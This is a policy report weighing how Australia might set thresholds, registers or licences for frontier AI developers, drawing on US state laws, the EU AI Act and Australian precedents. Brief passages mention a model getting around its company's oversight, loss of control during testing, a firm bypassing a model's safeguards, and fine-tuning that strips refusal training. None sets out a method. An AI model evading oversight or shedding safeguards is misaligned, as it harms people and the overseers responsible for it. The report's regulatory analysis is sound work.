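| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate other models | Covered | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Fuller duties if group revenue exceeds US$500 million | Covered, with the fuller duties | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue test | Covered, with the fuller duties | Not covered |
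| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue test | Covered, with the fuller duties | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | None for the risk report | Covered | Not covered |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers both models, while a threshold of 10^26 covers only Model A. The revenue test makes no difference here because the larger model belongs to the larger company. If Model A belonged to a lab with little revenue, the lab would be exempt from the fuller duties in the three American states.

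Illinois will also require a disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official text that predates the bill's final passage, copies most of New York's version but requires renewal every year. It also provides for a published list of developers, so New York and Illinois will both keep a register. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the disclosure duty, with the safety framework and audits following a year later.

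McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure of 10^26 to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, so the figure predates every model now at the frontier. According to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report on Australia's access to advanced AI, the compute needed for frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a model that matched the leaders in December 2026 would have used about a tenth of the compute of the leading models in August 2028.

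Australia could still have good reason to copy the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though it is ageing. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three US state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, so the largest developers already have to work out whether they exceed that threshold. They would not need a new calculation if Australia used the same one.

### What training compute misses

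Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But governments are worried about what a model can do, and the compute used to train it has become a less reliable guide to that, for several reasons.

A model can do more if it spends longer on a problem. At 2 operations per active parameter, Model B uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If Model B first works through a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extra reasoning does not affect whether it meets any threshold in the table.

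Distillation creates another gap in coverage. A developer can give a small model much of a large model's skill, with less compute, by training it on the large model's answers. Suppose Model A's developer distils it into a model with 50 billion active parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. The training compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended Act has no such clause.

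Better methods and better data also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Model A took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so if the next generation of methods halved the compute needed, a competitor could match it with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. Researchers try to correct for this with "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for gains in efficiency. But someone has to judge how large those gains are, so a statute that used effective compute would lose the main advantage of a plain count, which is that it needs no such judgement.

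Outsiders can rarely check how many operations a developer used in training, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the methods of counting them are unclear for some types of system. It also describes compute thresholds as operations per second, which measures how fast a computer runs. These laws count the total operations in a training run, so the same error would be serious in a statute. New York's more careful definition includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching from one to the other.

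### How many models each line would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. It estimates that 23 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that the research group Epoch AI had recorded. The later figures come from multiplying by the paper's median growth factors.

| End of year | Growth over the year | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
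|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 23 |
| 2025 | × 1.96 | 45 |
| 2026 | × 1.71 | 77 |
| 2027 | × 1.52 | 117 |
| 2028 | × 1.41 | 165 |

The paper's high projection for the end of 2028 is 306 models, with a 5 per cent chance that the count will be higher. For models above 10^26, the median is 81 and the high projection is 148. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts who expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. The two sets of projections are reasonably consistent. Both extrapolate from a short history, and the first dates from April 2025, so I would plan for the range rather than the median.

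These counts include old models that nobody sells any more. An Australian register would be shorter if developers could remove models they had withdrawn, though people can keep using a withdrawn model if its weights are public.

The choice of threshold also affects how closely each model can be examined. Merchant puts the Australian AI Safety Institute's budget at A$7.5 million a year. Divided among the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026, that is less than A$100,000 each, even if the Institute did nothing else. With 30 models, it would be A$250,000 each. On its present budget, the Institute could not test every model above 10^25 in any depth, although a regulator could easily keep a list of them.

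### Testing capability, counting money and designating models

A trigger based on capability is tied directly to the danger. For example, the law might cover any model that can break into a typical government website without human help. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a regulator can usually demand tests only from companies that the law already covers. The results also depend on the tools, time and instructions that the testers give the model.

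Leaving the test to developers would not solve the problem. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports evidence to British MPs that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. New York accepts this to some extent, since each large developer defines its own capability thresholds in its safety framework, but those thresholds affect how the developer manages a risk, not whether it has duties.

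Money is easier to verify, because companies have accounts and auditors. New York first used spending. In the version Hunton describes, a developer was "large" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that a model also had to pass a separate cost test. The amendments replaced both tests with a revenue test that Morrison Foerster finds identical to California's.

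The switch from spending to revenue leaves out a lab that has raised billions from investors and spent heavily but sold almost nothing. The revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab that passes US$500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, perhaps a year after it trained a model like Model A. However, a spending threshold weakens as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million then buys a larger model.

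An Australian drafter would have to specify whose revenue counts and where it must be earned. New York and Illinois count affiliates' revenue, so a small lab owned by a large group is treated as large. If only Australian revenue counted, almost every developer would be exempt at first, including the developer of Model A if it had only just begun selling in Australia.

Allowing the regulator to designate models, as in the EU, can cover models that fixed tests miss. If Model B proved unusually good at hacking, the regulator could designate it despite its modest compute. The regulator would need to publish its criteria and hear from the developer first. It would also need a way to find out about Model B's abilities, so designation works better alongside fixed tests than on its own.

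### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of the problems above come from trying to define coverage by product. The alternative is to choose a small number of companies and apply the duties to all their frontier AI work.

The case for covering companies rather than individual models is strong in Australia's circumstances. Security, staff conduct and incident handling, which are what went wrong in the Medicare affair, are matters for a whole company. A distilled or updated model needs no new coverage decision if its developer is already on the list. The ministers' phrase "frontier AI companies" suggests they are also thinking of coverage by company.

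A rule that applies to companies still needs a test beyond revenue, or it would cover large supermarkets and banks. It can also miss a small company with one very capable model. The duties have to be limited to certain models, because a frontier lab may also make a spelling checker that needs no safety report. Companies can try to avoid the rule by moving a model into a new subsidiary, though counting affiliates together prevents most of this.

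The American state laws combine the two approaches. A model's compute determines whether its developer is covered, the group's revenue determines the extent of the developer's duties, and the safety framework covers all the developer's frontier models. Australia could adopt the same structure with a lower first threshold. Any developer with a model above 10^25 FLOP would file a short notice, and those with a model above 10^26 FLOP or with high spending would have the full duties. Model B's developer would file one notice, and the regulator could designate it if the facts warranted further duties.

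That is close to the approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, which favours compute as an initial measure for identifying models that need further scrutiny. A first filter can be crude if it has few consequences for the models it identifies. The paper also warns that a threshold below the frontier may burden developers unnecessarily. When published in March 2025, it put the frontier at 10^25 and treated 10^26 as beyond the frontier.

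Because the numbers go out of date quickly, they probably belong in regulations rather than in the Act. South Korea's ministers can change theirs by decree. In New York, the state office may recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028, but legislators would have to pass them. An Australian Act could let the minister set the figure in a legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament could disallow. The minister would still have to use that power, and the Commission has been slow to update its own threshold.

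The threshold could also adjust automatically, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest known training run. If Model A were the largest, the threshold would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Model B would be covered. If the largest run doubled twice over the next year, the threshold would rise to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Model B would no longer be covered. This keeps the list of covered models short, but the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which is often secret, and a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors did.

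### When the duties begin

In the hypothetical timetable for Model A, training starts on 1 February 2027 and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. This example shows how much the choice of stage matters under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| The duties begin when | Date for Model A |
|---|---|
| The developer starts a run that it expects to pass the line | 1 February 2027 |
| The run passes the line | 23 March |
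| Staff start using the finished model | From 2 May |
| Sales begin | 1 September |

A rule that applied only from release would leave Model A unsupervised for seven months and would never have covered the model behind the Medicare incident. New York's coverage starts earlier, because under the text published by the New York State Senate, a person becomes a frontier developer when they start training a frontier model, though some duties apply only once the developer deploys it.

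The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without that exclusion, sending Model A to a testing firm in July would count as a release, and developers would have a reason to avoid outside tests. But a company might describe a trial with thousands of customers as evaluation, so an Australian version should probably limit the number or type of recipients.

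Internal use is harder to define, and New York's Act does not define it. The Act requires the framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally" and the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight. The run behind the Medicare incident was an internal evaluation, training or both, and a lawyer could argue that neither is "use". Safer wording would cover any operation of a model that can reach systems outside the company, whether the developer calls it training, testing or use.

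British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also want safeguards to apply during development. They count weak controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment among ten gaps in British protection. Australia's planned duty on security controls would also cover development.

Starting early would require a company to tell a foreign government about commercial plans that may not go ahead, since developers abandon some training runs. A leak could also help competitors. A short confidential notice would address most of these concerns, but a full safety report on a model that does not yet exist would be harder to justify.

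Some legislators have also exempted research bodies. New York exempts universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Such an exemption would make little difference in Australia at present, since no university here is likely to pay for a training run of this size.

### Modified models and published weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights (its trained parameters). An Australian firm downloads the model and uses another 10^23 FLOP to adapt it to hospital records. Is the firm now a frontier developer?

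Under New York's law, the adapted model is probably a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But the firm is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois text supports the same reading. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models.

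Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the downloaded model, that threshold is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 600 times what the hospital firm used.

Both approaches spare ordinary businesses, but they share a weakness. A modification that takes little compute can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so the compute spent on a change is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Australia could add a rule based on the change's effect, under which anyone who removes a frontier model's safeguards and supplies the result takes on the developer's duties for it. The rule would need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to test a model's defences.

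A regulator can achieve little through the original developer once the model's weights are published. New York's definition of deployment includes publishing weights, since it covers making a model available for modification or copying. But the British committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied and distributed, and it wants specific safeguards for irreversible releases. Any duty to assess such a model therefore has to apply before release.

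Once a model is released, the businesses Australia can reach are those that host it here. New York does not cover hosts. Australia could give them one light duty, such as checking that a model's developer is on the register before selling access to the model.

It would be a mistake to impose heavy duties on everyone who adapts an open model, at least while the government's advisers are encouraging the use of such models. The Joint Select Committee's final report, as Piper Alderman summarises it, recommends support for adapting models with publicly available parameters. Merchant points out that a copy held on Australian machines gives some protection if a foreign supplier cuts off access, although open models trail the frontier and age without updates. Heavy duties would weaken that protection. A complete exemption for open models would be too lenient, because it would cover the one kind of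 release that a developer can't undo.

### What connects a developer to Australia

Ministers have not said how their phrase "operate in Australia", quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, would apply to a company whose servers and staff are all in California.

| Link | Models A and B, sold from abroad | The Medicare prototype | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to users in Australia | Covered, if they meet the threshold | Only if the duty extends to a supplier's unreleased models | The developer can stop supplying |
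| Training in Australia | Not covered | Probably not covered | The developer can train elsewhere |
| Harm in Australia | Covered once harm occurs | Covered | Nobody has to file anything beforehand |

Supplying a model in Australia is the natural basis for requiring registration, because that test covers foreign companies before any harm occurs. American state laws differ in their territorial reach. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such limit and was meant to apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use, which would include practically every major developer in the world.

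"Can reach" is too broad for Australia because it would include a small foreign lab whose website an Australian found by accident. A better test would be whether the company offers its model to people in Australia, for instance by accepting Australian customers, quoting prices in Australian dollars or putting an app in the local app store. Supply through an intermediary should count too. Otherwise, the developer of Model A could sell only through a cloud company and say that it has no Australian customers.

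The Joint Select Committee's October letter, as summarised by UA.News, based the duty to give early access to models on training in Australia, and the duty to report incidents on deployment there. The early-access duty might deter companies from training in Australia, which the government wants them to do. A company choosing between Australia and Canada would weigh having to hand new models to an intelligence agency. Merchant argues that hosting American training runs would give Australia real bargaining power. She adds that Washington would want confidence that the host country won't use its jurisdiction over the facilities against American interests.

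A test based on harm in Australia suits offences better than registration duties. The rapid review suggested a new offence, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* calls "failure to prevent". The offence could cover the prototype wherever OpenAI trained it, but it would not give officials the name or telephone number of a contact before any harm occurred.

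The most useful approach would cover any company that supplies a frontier model to Australians, and apply the duties to the company as a whole rather than to each model it supplies. The company would report any incident that affects Australian systems and involves one of its frontier models, including unreleased ones. Other governments might object to Australia supervising laboratory work in their countries, so the duties on unreleased models should probably cover only security and incidents that reach Australia.

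### Local representatives

Australia could require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as the EU and South Korea do for some of them, because a duty is of little use if the regulator has no one to contact.

The law should require developers to appoint a representative when they make their first filing, whereas the EU lets them wait until a model goes on sale. The representative should have authority to answer questions and accept legal documents, and should be able to reach the developer's security team at any hour.

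A representative makes a developer easier to contact but may have no assets, so a fine may be no easier to collect. eSafety's court cases against foreign platforms show that Australian orders can be hard to enforce abroad even when the regulator knows whom to serve.

### Accepting filings made elsewhere

Model A's developer already has to prepare documents for Brussels and three American states. Asking for the same facts in a new format would add cost without giving Australia any new information. Most of the content of those documents should carry over to an Australian filing. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that a Meta executive told a British parliamentary committee that the company does not build separate models for different countries. Apple's language model for China is an exception, so a developer should have to declare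 that its Australian product is the same as the one in its foreign filing.

The Illinois text has a good mechanism for avoiding duplicate paperwork. Its state agency can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent if it matches the state's rules on incident reporting and independent audits. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as complying with Illinois law. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks Illinois law, so the state can still penalise it.

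Illinois designates only federal standards. A separate bill introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have treated developers as meeting its publication requirements if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The bill's main purpose was to limit liability for serious harm, so an Australian equivalent would be more generous to companies than it first appears.

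Australia should require developers to send it the documents directly, because New York's list names no models, the EU's notices are not public, and neither authority has to share its confidential documents with the Australian government. A developer could send the regulator a copy of its EU model report, with an Australian penalty for false statements. The arrangement also needs an end date or a review, because foreign duties can be revoked, as Biden's reporting rule was on his successor's first day in office.

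Australia could accept foreign evaluations on similar terms, as the Joint Select Committee suggested for labs that train offshore.

### Dependence and the risk of losing access

Every threshold and duty discussed above applies to companies that Australia cannot easily replace. Merchant reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, and that together they host about 90 per cent of global supercomputing capacity. GovAI, which serves Australian government agencies, runs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Merchant cites an estimate that building frontier models costs around US$500 billion, and concludes that even A$5 billion of public money would buy only models behind the frontier.

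The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the Joint Select Committee reaches the opposite conclusion and calls for national investment in AI. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Academy wants specialised models for work such as fighting bushfires and protecting the Great Barrier Reef, and those models would not replace a general-purpose frontier model.

Australians have already lost access to some frontier models once. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending access for everyone, including Americans. The Academy says this briefly left Australia without frontier AI, but Merchant describes the loss of two models from one company, and other developers' products were presumably still available. Australian organisations also had to wait for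 Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, which went first to the US government and a few mostly American firms.

None of these interruptions had anything to do with Australian regulation. They are good evidence that access is fragile, but not that a filing duty would end it. Several of the largest American developers signed the EU's code of practice and still sell there. However, the EU is a far larger market, and Merchant expects that shortages of computing power may lead companies to serve their biggest customers first. In that case, an Australian filing duty would give companies another reason to serve Australia later.

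The risk is greatest for smaller developers, because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose each hypothetical developer earns 1 per cent of its turnover in Australia, and that a representative, lawyers and an audit cost $300,000 a year. Model A's developer earns $20 million here, so compliance would take 1.5 per cent of its Australian turnover, which it could easily absorb. Model B's developer earns $1 million here, so compliance would take 30 per cent, and the company might reasonably decide to block Australian customers. Submitting a short notice with a copy of its European filing would cost far less.

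The largest companies are more likely to delay a product than to leave the market. A filing that needs approval, like Apple's in China, can hold up a product for months, but a simple notice need not delay it at all.

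## Choosing between a notice, a register and a licence

A notice, a register and a licence differ mainly in what makes a sale unlawful. This difference also affects what each costs to run and how it tends to fail.

| Form | When selling Model A is unlawful | What the regulator mostly pays for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Never, though not filing brings a fine | Staff to read the filings | Nobody reads them |
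| Register | When the model has no entry, if the law says so | Staff to keep entries complete and current | Entries go stale |
| Licence | Until the regulator approves, and after it withdraws approval | Specialists who can judge a model | Approval becomes routine |

Licensing would need far more staff than a register. About 77 models may exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. If an official spent one day on each register entry twice a year, the work would take 154 days, less than one full-time job. If a licence review took six specialists three months, thirty reviews a year would need 45 specialists, and the Australian AI Safety Institute's reported A$7.5 million would cover less than A$170,000 for each, including computing. The length of the review is a guess, but even a much shorter one would need a different kind of agency than a register would.

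Australia already runs three schemes from which a drafter could borrow.

### Critical infrastructure: a register closed to the public

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers assets such as hospitals, ports and electricity networks. The April 2025 text of the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) requires the head of the responsible department to keep a register of these assets and keep it secret. The company that runs an asset files operational information, and its direct owners file details of their interest and control. They generally have 30 days to file, and 30 days to update an entry after any event that makes it wrong.

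Failing to file carries a civil penalty of 50 penalty units. A unit was worth $330 at the start of 2026, and the maximum for a company is five times as many units, so a company could pay up to $82,500 for each breach. The department doesn't approve anything before the asset operates, but it can correct entries and add information from other sources. An AI regulator with the same power could open an entry for a developer that had not filed, using what it had published in California.

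The Act puts its safety duties in a separate part. Companies under that part must adopt a written risk management program, follow it and report on it within 90 days of the end of each financial year. The board must approve the report. Nobody can use the report as evidence against the company in civil penalty proceedings under the Act, which should make companies more candid. If a program is seriously deficient, officials can order the company to change it after inviting the company to respond.

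Most of this would suit frontier developers. Registration needs no accepted safety test, because an entry does not certify that the asset is safe. The Act also applies outside Australia, so it offers a precedent for duties on foreign companies. But a port, unlike an AI developer, can't leave the country to avoid filing. Ports also change slowly, whereas a developer could release an updated model and withdraw it within the 30 days allowed for updating an entry.

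A completely secret register would also have drawbacks. A hospital could not check whether Model B was on it, and outsiders could not easily judge its accuracy. When the Act was new, Resources Review, a mining trade publication, reported that the department head could share the information with federal and state ministers. Officials who handle incidents would also need access to an AI register.

### Industrial chemicals: scrutiny that rises with risk

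Anyone who imports or manufactures an industrial chemical in Australia must first register as a business for the year. The *Industrial Chemicals Act 2019* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019, October 2024 text) requires the scheme's Executive Director to grant an application if it is in order and the charge is paid. The public can see each business's name and registration number but not its address. A company that operates without registering risks a penalty of 500 penalty units, or $825,000, which is ten times the penalty for not filing under the infrastructure Act.

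The Executive Director can cancel a registration if the business gave false information or has recently broken the Act. The business gets written reasons and at least 20 working days to reply. If it loses its registration on either ground, it cannot apply again that year or in the next three years. Registration is therefore a formality for most companies but works like a licence for those with a bad record.

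Officials consider the chemicals separately. According to Chemycal, a trade information service, lower-risk chemicals can enter without an official assessment, but the business must keep records and report. Medium-to-high-risk chemicals need an assessment certificate. The rules made under the Act, as first published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2019), also require an annual declaration for every category.

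This structure fits frontier AI better than the other two. Each developer would register once, and the scrutiny of its models would depend on their risk. The chemicals Act also protects commercial secrets by allowing the Executive Director to decide on a general description of a chemical's use to replace the confidential one. A public AI register could likewise show a compute range and keep the exact figure confidential.

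The risk tiers are harder to copy. A chemical's properties are fixed and laboratories have established ways to measure its toxicity, whereas a model's danger depends on its tools, instructions and safeguards, which can all change with an update. Regulators would therefore have to sort models by rough proxies such as compute.

Two features of the chemicals scheme would be mistakes in an AI law. First, chemicals used only for research and development can qualify for one of the lighter categories. An equivalent rule for AI might have let the prototype behind the Medicare incident qualify too. Second, chemicals with a certificate move to a national inventory after five years, and other registered businesses can then introduce them. Five years is long enough to learn about a chemical such as a solvent, but a frontier model would be obsolete before that period ended.

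### Therapeutic goods: approval before supply

Despite its name, the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods works mostly as a licence. *Clarifying legislation related to cosmetic injectable products*, from the nurses' union ANMF (Vic Branch), explains that a medicine must be on the register before anyone can supply it in Australia, unless an exemption applies. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) assesses an application before adding the medicine. The main exception is for "listed" medicines, such as most vitamins, which go on the register largely on the supplier's own certification.

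Several parts of the therapeutic goods scheme would carry over to an AI licence. The table of contents of the Therapeutic Goods Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lists provisions on inspecting, correcting, publishing and removing entries, and penalties for false statements in requests to change them. An earlier text of the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019) includes exemptions for emergencies and for goods that are unavailable. An AI licence would need similar exemptions, because the government might urgently want to use an unapproved model to find weaknesses in its own networks. The TGA also recovers most of its costs from industry through fees and annual charges. If an AI regulator did the same, each developer would pay a large share because there are so few frontier developers.

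Enforcement would not carry over so easily, because medicines arrive in parcels that customs officers can open, while a model reaches its users over the internet. In January 2026 the TGA (2026) announced 11 infringement notices, totalling $43,560, to six individuals for allegedly importing or advertising unapproved goods unlawfully. Even the TGA's scheme lets people import certain unapproved medicines for themselves.

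The largest difference is in testing. A drug regulator can ask for trials that compare a fixed product with a placebo in patients with a particular disease. There is no accepted equivalent for a general-purpose model. Specialists can test whether a model breaks into a practice network or helps with dangerous biology, but there is no agreed score at which it is safe enough to sell. China has set pass marks, and its filing works as approval in practice, but those marks mostly concern prohibited content.

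A licence could still depend on narrower conditions that officials can check, such as whether the developer protects its weights to a stated security standard, whether outside testers had the access they requested, and whether somebody answers the emergency number. A developer with a dangerous model could meet all of these conditions, so the regulator should not present such a licence as proof of safety.

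### The case for a model registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments should begin by finding out who was training the largest models, because officials knew only what companies chose to tell them about generative AI. Under their proposal, developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself or the data files.

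Their registry is strict despite its short list of fields, because deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. The minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings is removal from the registry, which would make further use of the model unlawful. Whoever runs the registry could therefore in effect ban a product. An Australian law that copied this penalty should give developers reasons and a right of reply, as the chemicals Act does.

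Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate scrupulous companies from those that merit investigation. That works only if the government has another way to find companies that don't register. Export records, cloud providers and whistleblowers could help identify them.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent. They propose these fields:

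- the developer's identity and contacts, including an emergency contact;
- the model's name, its versions and whether it is open source;
- its number of parameters and general architecture;
- the compute used in training and afterwards;
- the amount, type and source of the training data;
- the hardware and the security around it;
- test results, the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release.

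Under the paper's example thresholds, a model qualifies if its training used at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or if it has at least 10^12 active parameters. Model A qualifies on compute alone, because its 6 × 10^13 training tokens and 5 × 10^11 active parameters are below the other two thresholds. Model B meets none of these tests, but it could qualify under a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP if testing showed that it made it easier to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

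Developers would register models before public release and check their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example through a loss of control during testing. They tie registration to release because earlier filings are less reliable and would cover many models that never reach the public. The Medicare incident is a good argument for adding a short filing before training.

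The registry would be confidential, apart from a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a model. Business customers would have to make that check or risk a fine. This duty could be the most useful part of the design for Australia, because Australia can enforce a rule more easily against an Australian bank than against a developer in California. The duty should fall on software suppliers, cloud companies and large buyers, since a small business such as a dental practice may not know which model its appointment software uses.

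### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues that penalties come too late for the most dangerous activities. It suggests considering a licence requirement for developers who want to release a frontier model widely. Developers would keep the licence only while they met safety standards. The paper compares this with the rules for medicines, aviation, banking and power generation.

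The paper also gives reasons to license development. Thieves can steal a model before release, and companies use models internally or try them out with paid testers. Some models may never go on general sale. A development licence could require a company to have security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment in place before a training run. The paper's precedents include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under restrictions.

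The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It says licensing is justified only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate, and it warns that licensing 2023's systems might be excessive. Models have become much more capable since then, so this warning needs revisiting. The objections fall into four groups, most of which appear in the paper itself.

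A licensing review delays access to useful models for hospitals and network defenders as well as for criminals. The usual reply to this objection is to license only the riskiest models. Australia could also shorten the review by accepting foreign test results.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen dominant companies, and suggest subsidies and support for smaller ones. Australian taxpayers are unlikely to subsidise a foreign company like Model B's developer, so a higher threshold is more practical.

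A 2023 paper found no comprehensive set of tests on which to base standards. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues rejected licensing for much the same reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that many regulations have focused on transparency and reporting because the technology and its governance are both so new.

One reply is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that nuclear plants already need one. The developer must then justify its own choice of tests, and the law need not set a pass mark. But the regulator needs people who can find flaws in an argument written by the company's best engineers. Without them, a safety case may be worse than a crude test, because a long, confidently written document is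 easy to approve.

**Security of the filed data.** Test results collected from every leading laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Anderljung and colleagues recommend collecting only what is clearly necessary, deleting it on schedule and limiting access to a few staff. This would reduce the damage from a leak but not remove the risk, which a detailed register would also carry. The weaknesses found in the Medicare portal give developers some reason to ask where the Australian government would keep their files.

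Newer work has tried to show that approval is more practical. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the American regulators for aircraft, drugs and nuclear power to argue that approval procedures protect developers who disagree with a decision and let agencies adapt the rules. It also claims that an AI scheme would necessarily be more flexible than older ones. That seems optimistic, because flexibility depends on how legislators draft the scheme and whether the agency has enough staff.

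*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests introducing approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for particular runs. This order gives the regulator time to hire and learn, but the plan needs to state what triggers each new stage, or companies will suspect that the notice is only the first step to a licence. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing systems among what it could enable.

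Events in June 2026 provided a new argument for licensing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which advocates compulsory vetting, examines the US order that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, and no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than its competitors. A government without an approval process may therefore still stop a model, but with less evidence and little warning.

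That is a strong case for settled procedures, but a separate power to suspend dangerous models could provide them without requiring a licence for every release. Third Way also says that the US$15 million budget of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, is too small for systematic safety assessments. An Australian licensing body would need to compete with CAISI for specialists.

### A specimen entry for Model A

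The entry below assumes a partly public register. Its dates come from the invented timetable in which Model A goes on sale on 1 September 2027.

| Field | Model A's entry | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, country and registration number | Public |
| Contact | Security officer available at any hour, and a deputy | Confidential |
| Compute range | Above 10^26 FLOP | Public |
| Exact compute | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, with the method of calculation | Confidential |
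| Release date | 1 September 2027 | Confidential until release, then public |
| Evaluations: scope | Subjects and dates of tests, and who ran them | Public |
| Evaluations: results | Scores, conditions and failures | Confidential |
| Safeguards: summary | Uses the developer blocks, and who is exempt | Public |
| Safeguards: technical settings | Filter designs and known ways round them | Not collected |
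| Incidents | Reference number and status of each report | Confidential, with yearly totals public |
| Weights, code and training data files | None | Not collected |

This list is shorter than the one in *AI Model Registries*. It leaves out architecture and hardware because the regulator would rarely need those details to identify a model or contact its developer, and they would be valuable to a thief. If an investigation required the filter designs, officials could inspect them on the developer's systems without keeping a copy.

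A hospital could use the public part of the register to confirm that Model A is registered and see whether anyone outside the company tested it. Registration would not mean that the model is safe. The search page should make this clear, because buyers who know the therapeutic goods register may otherwise assume that an entry means approval.

### When the filings would fall due

Day 0 in this timetable is 2 May 2027, when Model A's main training run ends. Training began on day −90, and the developer wants to start selling the model on day 122. The deadlines are illustrative. The licence covers only supply.

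| Day | Notice | Register | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −104 | Developer, contact and estimated compute | Same | Same |
| 30 | Final compute | Final compute | Final compute |
| 60 | | | Application with test results and safety case |
| 92 | | Full entry | Review under way |
| 122 | Sales begin | Sales begin | Review under way |
| 180 | | | Decision, and sales if the regulator approves |
| After release | Major changes | Changes within 30 days, and a check every six months | New application for a major change |

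The licence column allows 90 days for the review and 30 for the developer to answer questions, so sales would start 58 days late. To avoid the delay, the developer would have to apply on day 2, when it had barely begun to test the finished model. A regulator might save time by reading results as they arrived, but it would need staff available on each developer's schedule.

A licence to train would come much earlier. With a 120-day review, the developer would have to apply by day −210, or 4 October 2026. The regulator could judge the company's security and testing plans, but it couldn't test the model because the model wouldn't exist yet.

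Thirty days is too long to report some changes, whether under a notice, a register or a licence. If the security officer resigns, the regulator should have the new contact's telephone number within a day or two.

### How each form goes wrong

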